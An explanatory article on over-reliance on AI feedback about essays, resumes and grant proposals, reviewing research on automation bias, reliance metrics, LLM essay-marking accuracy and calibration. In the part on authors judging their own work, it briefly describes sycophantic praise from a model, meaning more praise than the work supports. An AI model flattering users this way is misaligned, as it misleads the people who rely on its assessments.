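# Over-reliance on AI feedback about essays, resumes and proposals

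## What over-reliance on an AI assessment means

People now often ask a language model to assess an essay, resume or grant proposal before anyone else reads it. The model may return a mark, a ranking, a verdict, or a list of strengths and weaknesses. Teachers, recruiters and reviewers use the same models to assess these documents. Over-reliance means following wrong AI output when one could have rejected it. Research on the problem began long before chatbots, with studies of autopilots, ships' navigation systems and clinical decision aids, and much of its vocabulary comes from those studies.

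Suppose an applicant has a funding proposal due the next morning and asks a chatbot whether it is ready. The chatbot calls it strong and lists nothing serious to fix, so she submits it unchanged. The budget does not cover the second year of the work, and the panel turns the proposal down. Whether she over-relied on the chatbot depends on what she would have done without its reply and whether she had any way to spot the mistake.

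### Trust, reliance and automation bias

In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of how people use automatic systems, Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. The applicant's good opinion of the chatbot is trust, and submitting the proposal unchanged is reliance. Either can occur without the other. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine but have no time to engage it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues give the reverse case of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best decision available.

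Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by what people do, so the distinction between the two affects what a study can show. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire scores for trust and intended reliance correlated only moderately (r = 0.425) with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, and accounted for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. A survey in which most students say they trust a chatbot's feedback is therefore weak evidence of how many act on it.

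People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of using them.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review centred on healthcare, reports that most research finds people perform better overall with decision aids, but that they often fail to recognise the new errors the aids can introduce. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, uses the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, which distinguishes two errors. A commission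 error is acting on wrong output, and an omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. The applicant would have made a commission error if the chatbot had told her to cut a section that the funder requires and she had cut it. Submitting the proposal with a gap in the budget that the chatbot's reply never mentioned is an omission error.

A favourable verdict may lead to omission errors in particular. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop searching for confirming evidence. The effect is reportedly strongest when the system's advice is that a case is normal. "Your proposal is strong", like a normal result, gives the reader nothing specific to check. This is only an analogy, and a diagnosis differs from an opinion of a proposal in ways discussed later in this section.

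Medicine also shows how large a commission effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

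### Four outcomes and two measures

When a person receives AI output that is either right or wrong, and either accepts or rejects it, there are four possible results.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Under-reliance is rejecting correct output, and appropriate reliance is accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. This usage is common, although *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes the term as not well defined in the literature.

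The table hides a difficulty. If a person accepts a right answer that she had already reached alone, her acceptance reveals nothing about whether she can judge the AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have participants decide first without advice, then show them the advice, then let them decide again. They count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ, and they compute two shares:

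- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept to the first decision.

Both run from 0 to 1. A low value on the first means under-reliance, a low value on the second means over-reliance.

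An example with invented numbers shows how the measures work. Ana and Ben each decide whether each of twenty paragraphs in their own essay needs rewriting, then read a model's verdicts and decide again. A teacher supplies the right answers. For each student, the first decision matches the model's verdict on eight paragraphs, which the measures leave out. Of the other twelve, the model is right on eight and the student's first decision is right on four.

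| Invented numbers | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 100% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Relative self-reliance | 25% | 75% |
| Accepted the model's verdict | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Right in the end | 7 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

Ana and Ben both accepted 75% of the verdicts. Ben rejected nearly all the wrong ones. Ana accepted three quarters of the right ones and three quarters of the wrong ones, so she did not tell them apart at all. They would look the same in a log that records only how often users click "accept". *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), in which students judged AI suggestions on their own data analysis proposals, likewise argues that reliance should be judged by how well it tracks the quality of the suggestions, not by how often people defer.

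Under-reliance on AI advice can be a bigger problem than over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants who saw the AI's advice without explanations erred mostly by relying on it too little. They switched to right advice in only 29.59% of the cases where they should have, but resisted wrong advice in 71.87%.

Both measures are needed because one can improve while the other gets worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples took right advice more often than people who saw only which features had influenced the AI, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. The ranges of plausible values were wide, roughly 0 to 33% for the increase in taking right advice and 1 to 25% for the decrease in resisting wrong advice.

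A single combined score can also mislead, because when most advice is right, a person can raise the score simply by following more of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the study found no evidence that explanations helped anyone tell right advice from wrong.

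### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Another weakness of counting errors case by case is that it judges a decision by how it turned out. Suppose Ana knows from experience that when she and the model disagree, the model is right two times in three, and she cannot tell from a given verdict whether it is right. Her best policy is to accept all twelve verdicts. She will be right on eight, compared with the seven she managed by picking and choosing, and will follow four wrong verdicts. Those four count as over-reliance in the table of outcomes, though she could not have done better with what she knew.

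Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build their definition around this problem. They define a person's reliance level as a probability,

γ = Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H],

where a is the final decision, y^AI the AI's recommendation and y^H the person's own. In words, γ is the chance that the person goes with the AI when the two differ. They then ask what a rational decision-maker would do with the same information, one who weighs the probabilities correctly and picks the option with the higher expected payoff. Her reliance level is the appropriate one. A person over-relies if his or her level lies above it and under-relies if it lies below. On this definition a single bad outcome proves nothing.

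The framework also divides the loss into two parts. In the example of Ana and Ben, if the essays contain enough evidence to tell every good verdict from every bad one, a perfect judge would accept eight verdicts and get all twelve paragraphs right. Both students accepted nine, and the best possible score with nine acceptances is eleven. Guo and colleagues call the missing paragraph reliance loss, the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. Ben loses nothing more, but Ana drops from eleven to seven because she accepted the wrong verdicts. This further drop is discrimination loss, and telling her to trust the model less would not fix it.

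Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants followed the AI more often than was optimal, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews. The AI outperformed the participants so consistently that a rational person would gain little from consulting human judgement, so it would have been sensible to accept nearly all of its advice. Schemmer and colleagues used the same kind of task but chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. The same acceptance rate could be careless there, since anyone who accepted everything would have scored 50%.

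This is why the definition of over-reliance needs its second half, "when one could have rejected it". Schemmer and colleagues, who do count case by case, restrict their approach to tasks where a good part of the AI's errors follow some pattern that a person might detect. If the errors are random, they accept that the only sensible choice is to follow whichever does better on average, the person or the AI. The same condition applies to the applicant, who could have found the error by checking the budget against the work plan. If only a specialist on the panel would have known about the weakness, her decision to submit would look unlucky rather than over-reliant.

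### The opposite tendency

People also reject algorithms that would serve them better than their own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this tendency. In its first study, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real MBA students had done, using data such as test scores, work experience and a rating of essay quality. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 practice cases with the true results and the model's forecasts, their own, or both, while a control group saw none. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus over ten new cases.

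The model outperformed the human forecasters in all five of the paper's studies. Even so, participants who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same error. Seeing an algorithm err thus triggers algorithm aversion, which leads to under-reliance.

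### Judging one's own work

An author, meaning a person whose own document is under assessment, rarely finds out that an AI's assessment was wrong. The MBA forecasters learned the true result after every practice case, but a grant applicant waits months for a decision, and a job seeker may never hear back. Even a rejection seldom reveals whether the chatbot's verdict was wrong, since the other applicants may have been strong or the money short. If people lose confidence by seeing errors, authors have little reason to lose theirs. This is an inference from forecasting experiments, and Dietvorst and colleagues did not test it on authors.

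There is often no answer key either. Researchers know whether a hotel review in these experiments is genuine or fake, but the strength of a proposal is a matter of judgement, and the usual substitute for an answer key, marks from human readers, is an imperfect standard. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by planting errors. Four of the eight suggestions each student received contained a deliberate flaw, such as invented references or an irrelevant data source. This method works well for specific edits, but planting an error in an overall verdict is harder because someone must first establish the right verdict.

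The author also has a stake in the answer. The applicant wanted the proposal to be ready and probably half believed it was, in which case the chatbot merely agreed with her. Schemmer and colleagues' measures exclude such agreement by design, because it doesn't show whom the person relied on. But agreement can do harm when it ends the search for problems, for instance if the applicant would otherwise have shown the draft to a colleague. Sycophantic praise from a model, meaning more praise than the work supports, makes such false agreement more likely. To detect the harm, a study has to compare authors who received the assessment with similar authors who did not.

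Unlike an author, a decision-maker (the teacher, recruiter or reviewer who judges someone else's document) has no pride invested in it and can compare it with others in the pile. However, *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, task complexity and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely in medicine, and a recruiter with several hundred resumes works under all of them. An author who over-relies on an AI assessment mostly harms her own chances, but a recruiter who does so harms an applicant who may not know that a model was involved.

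Reliance on an assessment is much harder to observe than reliance on a suggested edit. A suggestion is a specific change that the author can accept or reject, so an experimenter can record and score each decision. Tao and colleagues point out that commercial writing assistants often present a long list of suggestions and then ask only whether to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, while choosing among the suggestions requires evaluating and acting on each one separately. An assessment has no accept button, so people act on it by submitting, by ceasing to revise, or by moving a candidate up a list, and any of these may have other causes.

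## How accurately models judge essays, resumes and proposals

People trust an AI assessment too much when its accuracy doesn't justify their trust. Accuracy is easiest to test on student essays, because examiners have already marked them and researchers can compare a model's marks with theirs. Resumes and proposals rarely have marks, so a model's accuracy on them is harder to measure.

### Marks for university essays

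*AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, published by the University of Cambridge in May 2026, gave the first results of one such test. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) reported it in full in October. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, marked 761 psychology assignments that 125 students had submitted for their degrees at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University. Most were essays or exam answers, but some were research reports and case studies. Each already had an official mark out of 100. For each model, the researchers tried 27 versions of the marking prompt on a fifth of the assignments and kept the one that gave the smallest error, which is more care than most students would take over a prompt. They then tested the models on the other 608 assignments.

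British universities group marks into classes. A mark of 70 or more is a First, 60 to 69 an upper second (2:1), 50 to 59 a lower second (2:2), 40 to 49 a Third, and anything lower a fail. The table shows how often the models put an assignment in the same class as the human examiner.

| Same class as the examiner | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 47.8% | 36.8% |
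| GPT-5.4 | 58.5% | 47.8% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.3% | 56.5% | 34.3% |
| Weighted average of the three | 63.2% | 52.9% | 34.9% |

These percentages overstate how well the models judged the essays. At Cambridge, 53% of the assignments in the test had a human mark in the 60s, so a marker who gave every assignment a 2:1 without reading it would have been right 53% of the time. At Manchester Met, the same rule would have been right 36% of the time, slightly more often than the weighted average of the three models. The models' marks did have some relation to quality. At Manchester Met, their combined marks had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the human marks, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. But a student there would have learned little from them about which class her essay would get.

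The models' average error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Met than at Cambridge, mostly because they were less accurate on work of the same standard. For assignments in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge. The May announcement attributed the gap between universities to the range of grades, which was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Met, but in the full analysis Corsi and colleagues calculate that the different mix of grades accounts for only 0.4 of the 3.1 marks. They could not establish whether the assignments, the students' writing or local marking habits explained the rest, so a good result at one university is weak evidence about another.

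Adding the university's full marking rubric to the prompt improved no model's accuracy and raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks. A warning that models tend to bunch their marks in the middle, with an instruction to use the whole scale, helped none of the three models and made Claude slightly less accurate. Each mark also came with a confidence statement, but Corsi and colleagues found these statements uninformative and left them out of the analysis.

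### What weak, middling and strong authors would be told

Corsi and colleagues found that the models made their largest errors on the best and worst work. On average, the models marked assignments with a human mark below 50 about 11.6 marks too high and Firsts about 11.9 marks too low, a pattern called range compression.

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) examines whether ChatGPT can give students a useful indication of the standard of their work before they submit it. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria through the ordinary web interface. The essays were about 1,500 words long and were chosen to cover a wide range of marks. The study used four prompting conditions. In the first, the model had only the essay and the rubric. In the second, it had the same material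 but marked the essays one after another in a single chat. The other two added human marks as guidance, either alone or with the markers' written feedback.

The models' average marks were tolerably close to the human average of 66.1, ranging from 3.6 marks below it to 7.3 above. On individual essays, ChatGPT's marks ranged from 24 below the human marker's to 21 above. Such errors cancel out in an average over 50 essays, but each student receives only one mark, so the error in it remains.

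Kay and colleagues then estimated how the models' marks changed with essay quality. The table uses their results to predict the models' marks for three students whose essays a human examiner would mark at 50, 65 and 80. The middle prediction is interpolated from the other two. The last column gives the average error that Corsi and colleagues found for work in the same part of the scale.

| Human mark | Predicted ChatGPT mark (Kay and colleagues) | Average error on similar work (Corsi and colleagues) |
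|---|---|---|
| 50, a low 2:2 | about 66 | 2.9 too high |
| 65, a middling 2:1 | about 66 or 67 | 3.9 too low |
| 80, a high First | about 67 | 11.9 too low |

ChatGPT would tell all three students that they had written a 2:1. The student with the weak essay would have a reason to hand it in without revising it, and the student with the excellent one might start rewriting passages that an examiner would have admired. Only the student in the middle would get a roughly accurate grade, and she would have no way of knowing it was accurate. Kay and colleagues conclude that students would be unwise to use these models to benchmark their own performance.

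In both studies, AI marks rose by less than the human marks did, but the size of the shortfall differed. In Kay and colleagues' analysis, ChatGPT's mark rose by only 0.038 for each additional mark from the human examiner. In the psychology study, the increase was 0.30 for Claude, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.25 for GPT, so a ten-mark difference between two assignments shrank to about three marks.

Some of this flattening would appear even if a second human did the marking. The slope that relates one set of marks to another is

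b = r × (s₂ / s₁),

where b is the average rise in the second marker's mark for each extra mark from the first, r is the correlation between the two sets, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, which measure how widely each marker spreads the marks. Suppose two examiners spread their marks equally and their marks correlate at 0.7. An essay that the first examiner puts 20 marks above the average will then get, on average, 14 above it from the second. The second examiner hasn't compressed anything. Some essays at the top of the first examiner's list are there partly by luck, and a fresh reading brings them down.

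Corsi and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate this effect from real error by the models, since each assignment had only one official mark. But the models also used less of the scale than the examiners did. The standard deviation of the models' marks was between 46% and 83% of the examiners', depending on the model and university. The models therefore did compress their marks, though the errors of nearly 12 marks at the extremes probably overstate how much.

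A university with a sample of marked work can partly correct a model's marks. Adding 3.9 marks to each of Claude's marks reduced its average error from 7.39 to 6.71. Stretching the marks to match the spread of the examiners' marks raised the average error to 7.58, because it also enlarged the model's mistakes about individual assignments.

AI models do not always bunch their marks more tightly than human markers do. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 mark short physics essays at Durham University. Without a mark scheme, the models' marks were lower and more widely spread than the human marks, averaging 52.4 with a standard deviation of 11.0, against 66.3 and 6.1. The researchers then gave the models the human markers' guidance and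 five marked scripts. Seeing what normal marks looked like raised the models' average to 64.0 and narrowed the standard deviation to 4.3, below the human figure.

Marks may also depend on how a student uses the chat. In Kay and colleagues' study, both versions of ChatGPT gave their highest marks, about seven above the human average, when they marked essays one after another in the same conversation. The researchers could not explain this and did not test successive drafts of a single essay, but it is still a reason to be cautious about a mark given late in a long conversation.

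The marks for separate criteria were less accurate than the total, though they are more useful to students who want to know what to improve. GPT-4o's average mark for content was 16.1 too high when it marked the essays in one chat, and its average mark for presentation was 8 too low when it had only the essay and rubric. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the total, so the overall mark can be plausible even when the separate marks are a poor guide to which part of the essay is weak.

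### Length, language and minor mistakes

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each text, nearly all of them linguistic, and grouped them into six broad dimensions. Together with the student's university, these accounted for 32% to 36.5% of the variation in each model's marks but only 11.1% of the variation in the examiners' marks. Both the models and the examiners gave higher marks to longer, more informative assignments and to those with richer vocabulary. Sentence complexity was the only dimension associated with higher marks from the models that had no detectable relation to the examiners' marks. These findings support a narrower claim than the Cambridge announcement, which described the models as oversensitive to language, with higher marks for longer essays, a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences.

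A student who makes her sentences more elaborate may therefore get a higher mark from the model but not from the examiner. The analysis is correlational, so it does not prove that changing the sentences would change the mark.

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and three generations of Meta's Llama on over 5,000 essays by American school pupils and by undergraduates learning English. They too found that scores were compressed. Unlike the models in the Cambridge announcement, which reportedly gave credit for length, these models scored short, thinly argued essays higher than human raters did. They also marked down long, well-developed essays for small spelling and grammar errors that human raters overlooked.

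The two findings about length conflict less than they seem to. The psychology examiners' marks rose with length and information at least as steeply as the models' marks did, so the models did not clearly give more credit than humans for additional material in either study. However, little else explained the examiners' marks, while the models' marks closely followed measurable features of the text. Mathew and colleagues based their explanation on reading essays on which models and humans disagreed strongly, and they note that existing datasets cannot test whether human raters really forgive small errors when the argument is good.

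Other work supports the finding on small errors. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) found that models often scored grammar and conventions more harshly than human raters did, and that this bias was large and stable. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a Llama model and Qwen 2.5 72B gave essays lower scores than the human standard when the phrasing was informal or non-native. Someone writing in a second language could therefore get too harsh an assessment and spend her time polishing sentences when the examiner would care more about the argument.

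Mathew and colleagues also compared the models' scores with the accompanying comments. Essays with high scores generally received more praise, and those with low scores more criticism. This consistency makes an assessment persuasive, but it is not independent evidence that the score is right, because the same model produces the score and the comments in the same reply. If the score is too high, the praise is likely to be too generous as well.

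### Why a repeatable mark can still be wrong

Someone who doubts a chatbot's mark and asks again in a new chat will usually get a similar one. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, and the degree class stayed the same for between 86.7% and 99.4% of them, depending on the model. When Kay and colleagues had ChatGPT mark 15 essays five times, the overall marks for a typical essay had a standard deviation of only 1.5 for GPT-4o and 2.0 for GPT-5.1 Instant.

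Researchers call marking reliable if the same work gets the same mark each time, and valid if the mark reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. The repeated marking in the psychology study shows that the models' errors were not random. An essay that deserved 50 and got 62 would probably get about 62 again, and its author might wrongly take the second mark as confirmation of the first.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 models, including several versions of Claude, Amazon's Nova and Llama, on 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam and 1,400 English school essays. Each model usually marked each essay three times. Averaging a model's repeated marks made them more stable but not as accurate as a trained human marker's. The harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on the same Brazilian essays, which are marked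 from 0 to 1,000. Even so, all 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures how well a model puts essays in the right order and is unaffected if all its marks are too high, so it cannot reveal this difference in harshness.

Severity also shifted between older and newer versions of a model in all five comparisons, by as much as 133 points. A writer whose second draft gets a better mark may be seeing the effect of a model update between drafts. Sunkavalli is an independent researcher and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed, but Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data and reported two hypotheses that failed.

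Models from different companies often err in the same direction, so a second model does not give a fully independent opinion. In the psychology study, all three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of the assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were unrelated. Manchester Met was where the models agreed most with one another and least with the examiners. Asking Claude to check GPT's mark, or averaging the two marks, would have left much of the shared error in place.

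A model with a small average error may still be unable to tell good work from bad. Yeadon and colleagues give the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who awards the same five marks in reverse order gets the average and spread right but ranks the essays backwards. On the physics essays in their study, the models' average error fell from between 9.6 and 25.1 marks without any mark scheme to between 3.0 and 5.9 with the example scripts, but their rank agreement with the human markers stayed near zero.

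The improvement in error required no skill at judging essays. Individual human marks had a standard deviation of only 6.1, so a marker who gave every script the human average would have had an average error of at most about six marks. A model that has learned which marks are usual can look accurate in the same way. It may give an ordinary essay the right mark, but it would give any other essay much the same mark.

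### How far human markers agree

Disagreement between examiners limits how closely a model can match them. Earlier research on British psychology degrees, cited by Corsi and colleagues, found correlations between first and second markers of 0.47 to 0.93 in compulsory courses, and lower ones in some optional courses. Another study of university exam answers found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72. GPT-5.4's rank correlation of 0.67 with the Cambridge examiners is respectable by comparison, but the best single model reached 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Met, at or below the bottom of the human range.

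Yeadon and colleagues' five markers barely agreed on how to rank the physics scripts. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054, and their marks for the same script differed by 6.84 on average. The models' failure to reproduce the markers' rankings is therefore weak evidence against the models, though it doesn't support them either.

The best result for the models comes from Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*. GCSEs are the national exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners independently marked each of 32,534 answers to mock exam questions, 899 of them in English. Fox and colleagues then asked whether a model agreed with each examiner as closely as the examiners agreed with each other. They measured this with quadratic weighted kappa,

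κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ.

Here O is how often one marker gives mark i and the other gives mark j, E is how often this would happen by chance, and the weight w grows with the square of the distance between the marks. Identical marks give a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. In English, the two examiners had a kappa of 0.65 with each other, while GPT-5.5 had an average kappa of 0.75 with the two of them. The difference is plausibly between 0.04 and 0.14.

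A model can agree with two examiners more than they agree with each other if its marking is less idiosyncratic than theirs. Suppose that each examiner's mark combines a fair judgement of the essay with some personal quirk. The two examiners then differ because of both sets of quirks, while a marker with few quirks of its own would differ from each examiner mainly because of that examiner's. GPT-5.5's result is what one would expect from a competent second marker, though two examiners are too few to represent examiners in general.

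The table compares human and model figures. The rows use different measures and tasks, so the figures are best compared within a row.

| Material | Agreement between humans | Agreement of models with humans |
|---|---|---|
| American school essays, kappa (Mathew and colleagues) | 0.72 | 0.01 to 0.30, for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini and Llama 2 to 4 |
| GCSE English, kappa (Fox and colleagues) | 0.65 | 0.75, for GPT-5.5 |
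| Psychology assignments, rank correlation (Corsi and colleagues) | 0.47 to 0.93, from earlier studies | 0.34 to 0.67, for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash |
| Physics essays, rank correlation (Yeadon and colleagues) | 0.05 | near zero, for five models including GPT-5.2 |

Newer models may explain part of the contrast between the two sets of school essays, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Mathew and colleagues found no steady improvement from one generation of models to the next, and GPT-5.4 did poorly at Manchester Met only months before the GCSE study. The models in the GCSE study also used a mark scheme written for the question, with separate marks for content and technical accuracy. Examiners marking degree essays rely much more on their own judgement of what a good answer would contain.

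The GCSE result calls for some caution because the English figures cover only eight questions and all three researchers work for Medly AI, the company whose mock exams supplied the data. They also report each model's bias as an average over all essays, so leniency towards weak work and harshness towards strong work can cancel out. Still, the result is strong evidence against a general rule that models cannot mark essays. On this evidence, a pupil who gives GPT-5.5 a GCSE English answer and its mark scheme has good reason to trust the mark about as much as one examiner's, but a psychology student at Manchester Met does not have that reason.

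Even a perfect estimate of an essay's quality would not tell a student exactly what mark to expect, because her examiner might be harsher or kinder than average. A single mark from a chatbot, such as 66, therefore looks more precise than any human or AI marker can be.

### Resumes

None of these marking studies tested resumes, so applying their findings to job seekers relies on analogy. Resumes also have no equivalent of an examiner's mark to compare a model's assessment with. The assessment could count as accurate if it matches an experienced recruiter's opinion, or if the applicants it rates highly later do the job well, and a model might meet only one of these standards.

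If models differ in severity as much on resumes as Sunkavalli found on essays, an applicant could pass an employer's fixed cut-off with one model and fail it with another, or fail because the supplier had updated the model since the previous round. Ranking applicants instead would avoid this problem if the same version assessed them all. Range compression would still make the ranking less reliable, because the strongest applicants would score only slightly above ordinary ones and small errors could change the order.

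An applicant may also get advice from the same model that the employer uses for screening. The danger is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own writing above equally good writing by others. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a possible example. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 Estonian school-leaving essays, and a GPT-based grader gave 19 of them the maximum of 27 points and the other 26. The same grader gave real students an average of 18.2 points, while human graders gave them an average of 13.95. None of the 764 student essays received full marks from both human graders.

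This does not prove self-preference, because GPT-4.1 may write better exam essays than most school-leavers. To separate the two explanations, human graders would have to mark both sets of essays without knowing which were which. If the model grader was favouring its own kind of prose, and if the same happens with resumes, an applicant who lets the employer's model rewrite her resume would gain an advantage unrelated to her qualifications. A high rating from the model would then be a good sign that she will pass the automated screen, but a poor guide to what a human interviewer will think. An equally qualified applicant who wrote his own resume would be at a disadvantage, and neither of them would be likely to find out why.

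### Proposals and theses

Only 11 of the psychology study's 761 assignments were research proposals or portfolios, too few to support conclusions about proposals. For longer research documents, Kay and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Tensen, Carey and Grainger in which a range of models critiqued doctoral theses. The models' judgements aligned very poorly with human assessment. Kay and colleagues take this as a sign that models match human judgement much less closely as student work becomes more complex.

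Judging a grant proposal, like judging a thesis, requires specialist knowledge of what is new and feasible, but some parts of a proposal are much easier to check. When Yeadon and colleagues had the same five models mark answers to university physics exam questions, the models' marks had rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.69 with those of human markers, even without the official solutions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not students, wrote the answers, which may have made the models' task easier. Even so, the contrast with the essays suggests that a chatbot may be more useful for checking whether a budget covers a project's second year than for deciding whether the project deserves funding.

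In another experiment, the researchers gave the models deliberately wrong solutions to use when marking a separate set of physics questions. The average error of the five models combined rose to 31.6% of the available marks, from 12.7% without any solution and 8.3% with the correct one. The models penalised correct answers for differing from the false solution. In the same way, an applicant who pastes in last year's funding criteria, or her own mistaken summary of what the funder wants, could get a confident assessment against the wrong standard.

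## Experiments on how confident wording changes trust

People who ask a chatbot to judge an essay or a proposal rarely have a human assessment to compare with the reply, so they may rely mainly on how confident it sounds to decide whether it is right. That helps them only if models sound more confident when they are more often right. For confident wording to mislead them, it must affect how much they trust the reply. Researchers have studied both questions, mostly using factual questions rather than judgements of quality.

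### How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy

Expressed confidence is how sure a model sounds, either in words ("this is clearly a 2:1") or in a stated number. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right.

The usual measure of a mismatch is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

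ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|.

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ the number in group m, confₘ the average confidence in that group and accₘ the share of its answers that are right. Zero means that confidence and accuracy match perfectly. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them completely.

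Suppose three chatbots each judge whether 20 paragraphs of an essay need rewriting, and each is right about 14.

| Invented numbers | Stated confidence | Right | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 95% for all 20 | 14 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Chatbot B | 70% for all 20 | 14 of 20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Chatbot C | 90% for ten, 50% for ten | 9 of 10, 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.74 |

Chatbot A is overconfident. Chatbot B is perfectly calibrated, but an author using it still can't tell which six verdicts to doubt. An author using Chatbot C can find five of the six mistakes by checking the ten verdicts it gave with 50% confidence.

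The probability a model assigns to an answer, which users normally don't see, may be a better guide to its errors than its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with readers' confidence in the model's answers. The study used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions and a small version of GPT-4o for trivia. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

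The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78 for the three models. People who read the explanations did only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. These models are now old, and every question had a known answer.

Newer models did no better when judging quality. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the confidence statements they gave with their marks were uninformative. To be well calibrated, Claude's confidence in the degree class would have needed to average about 55% at Cambridge and 37% at Manchester Met. A student couldn't infer either figure from feedback such as "this is a solid 2:1".

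For proposals, which usually have no answer key, calibration is hard even to test.

### Why training may reward sounding sure

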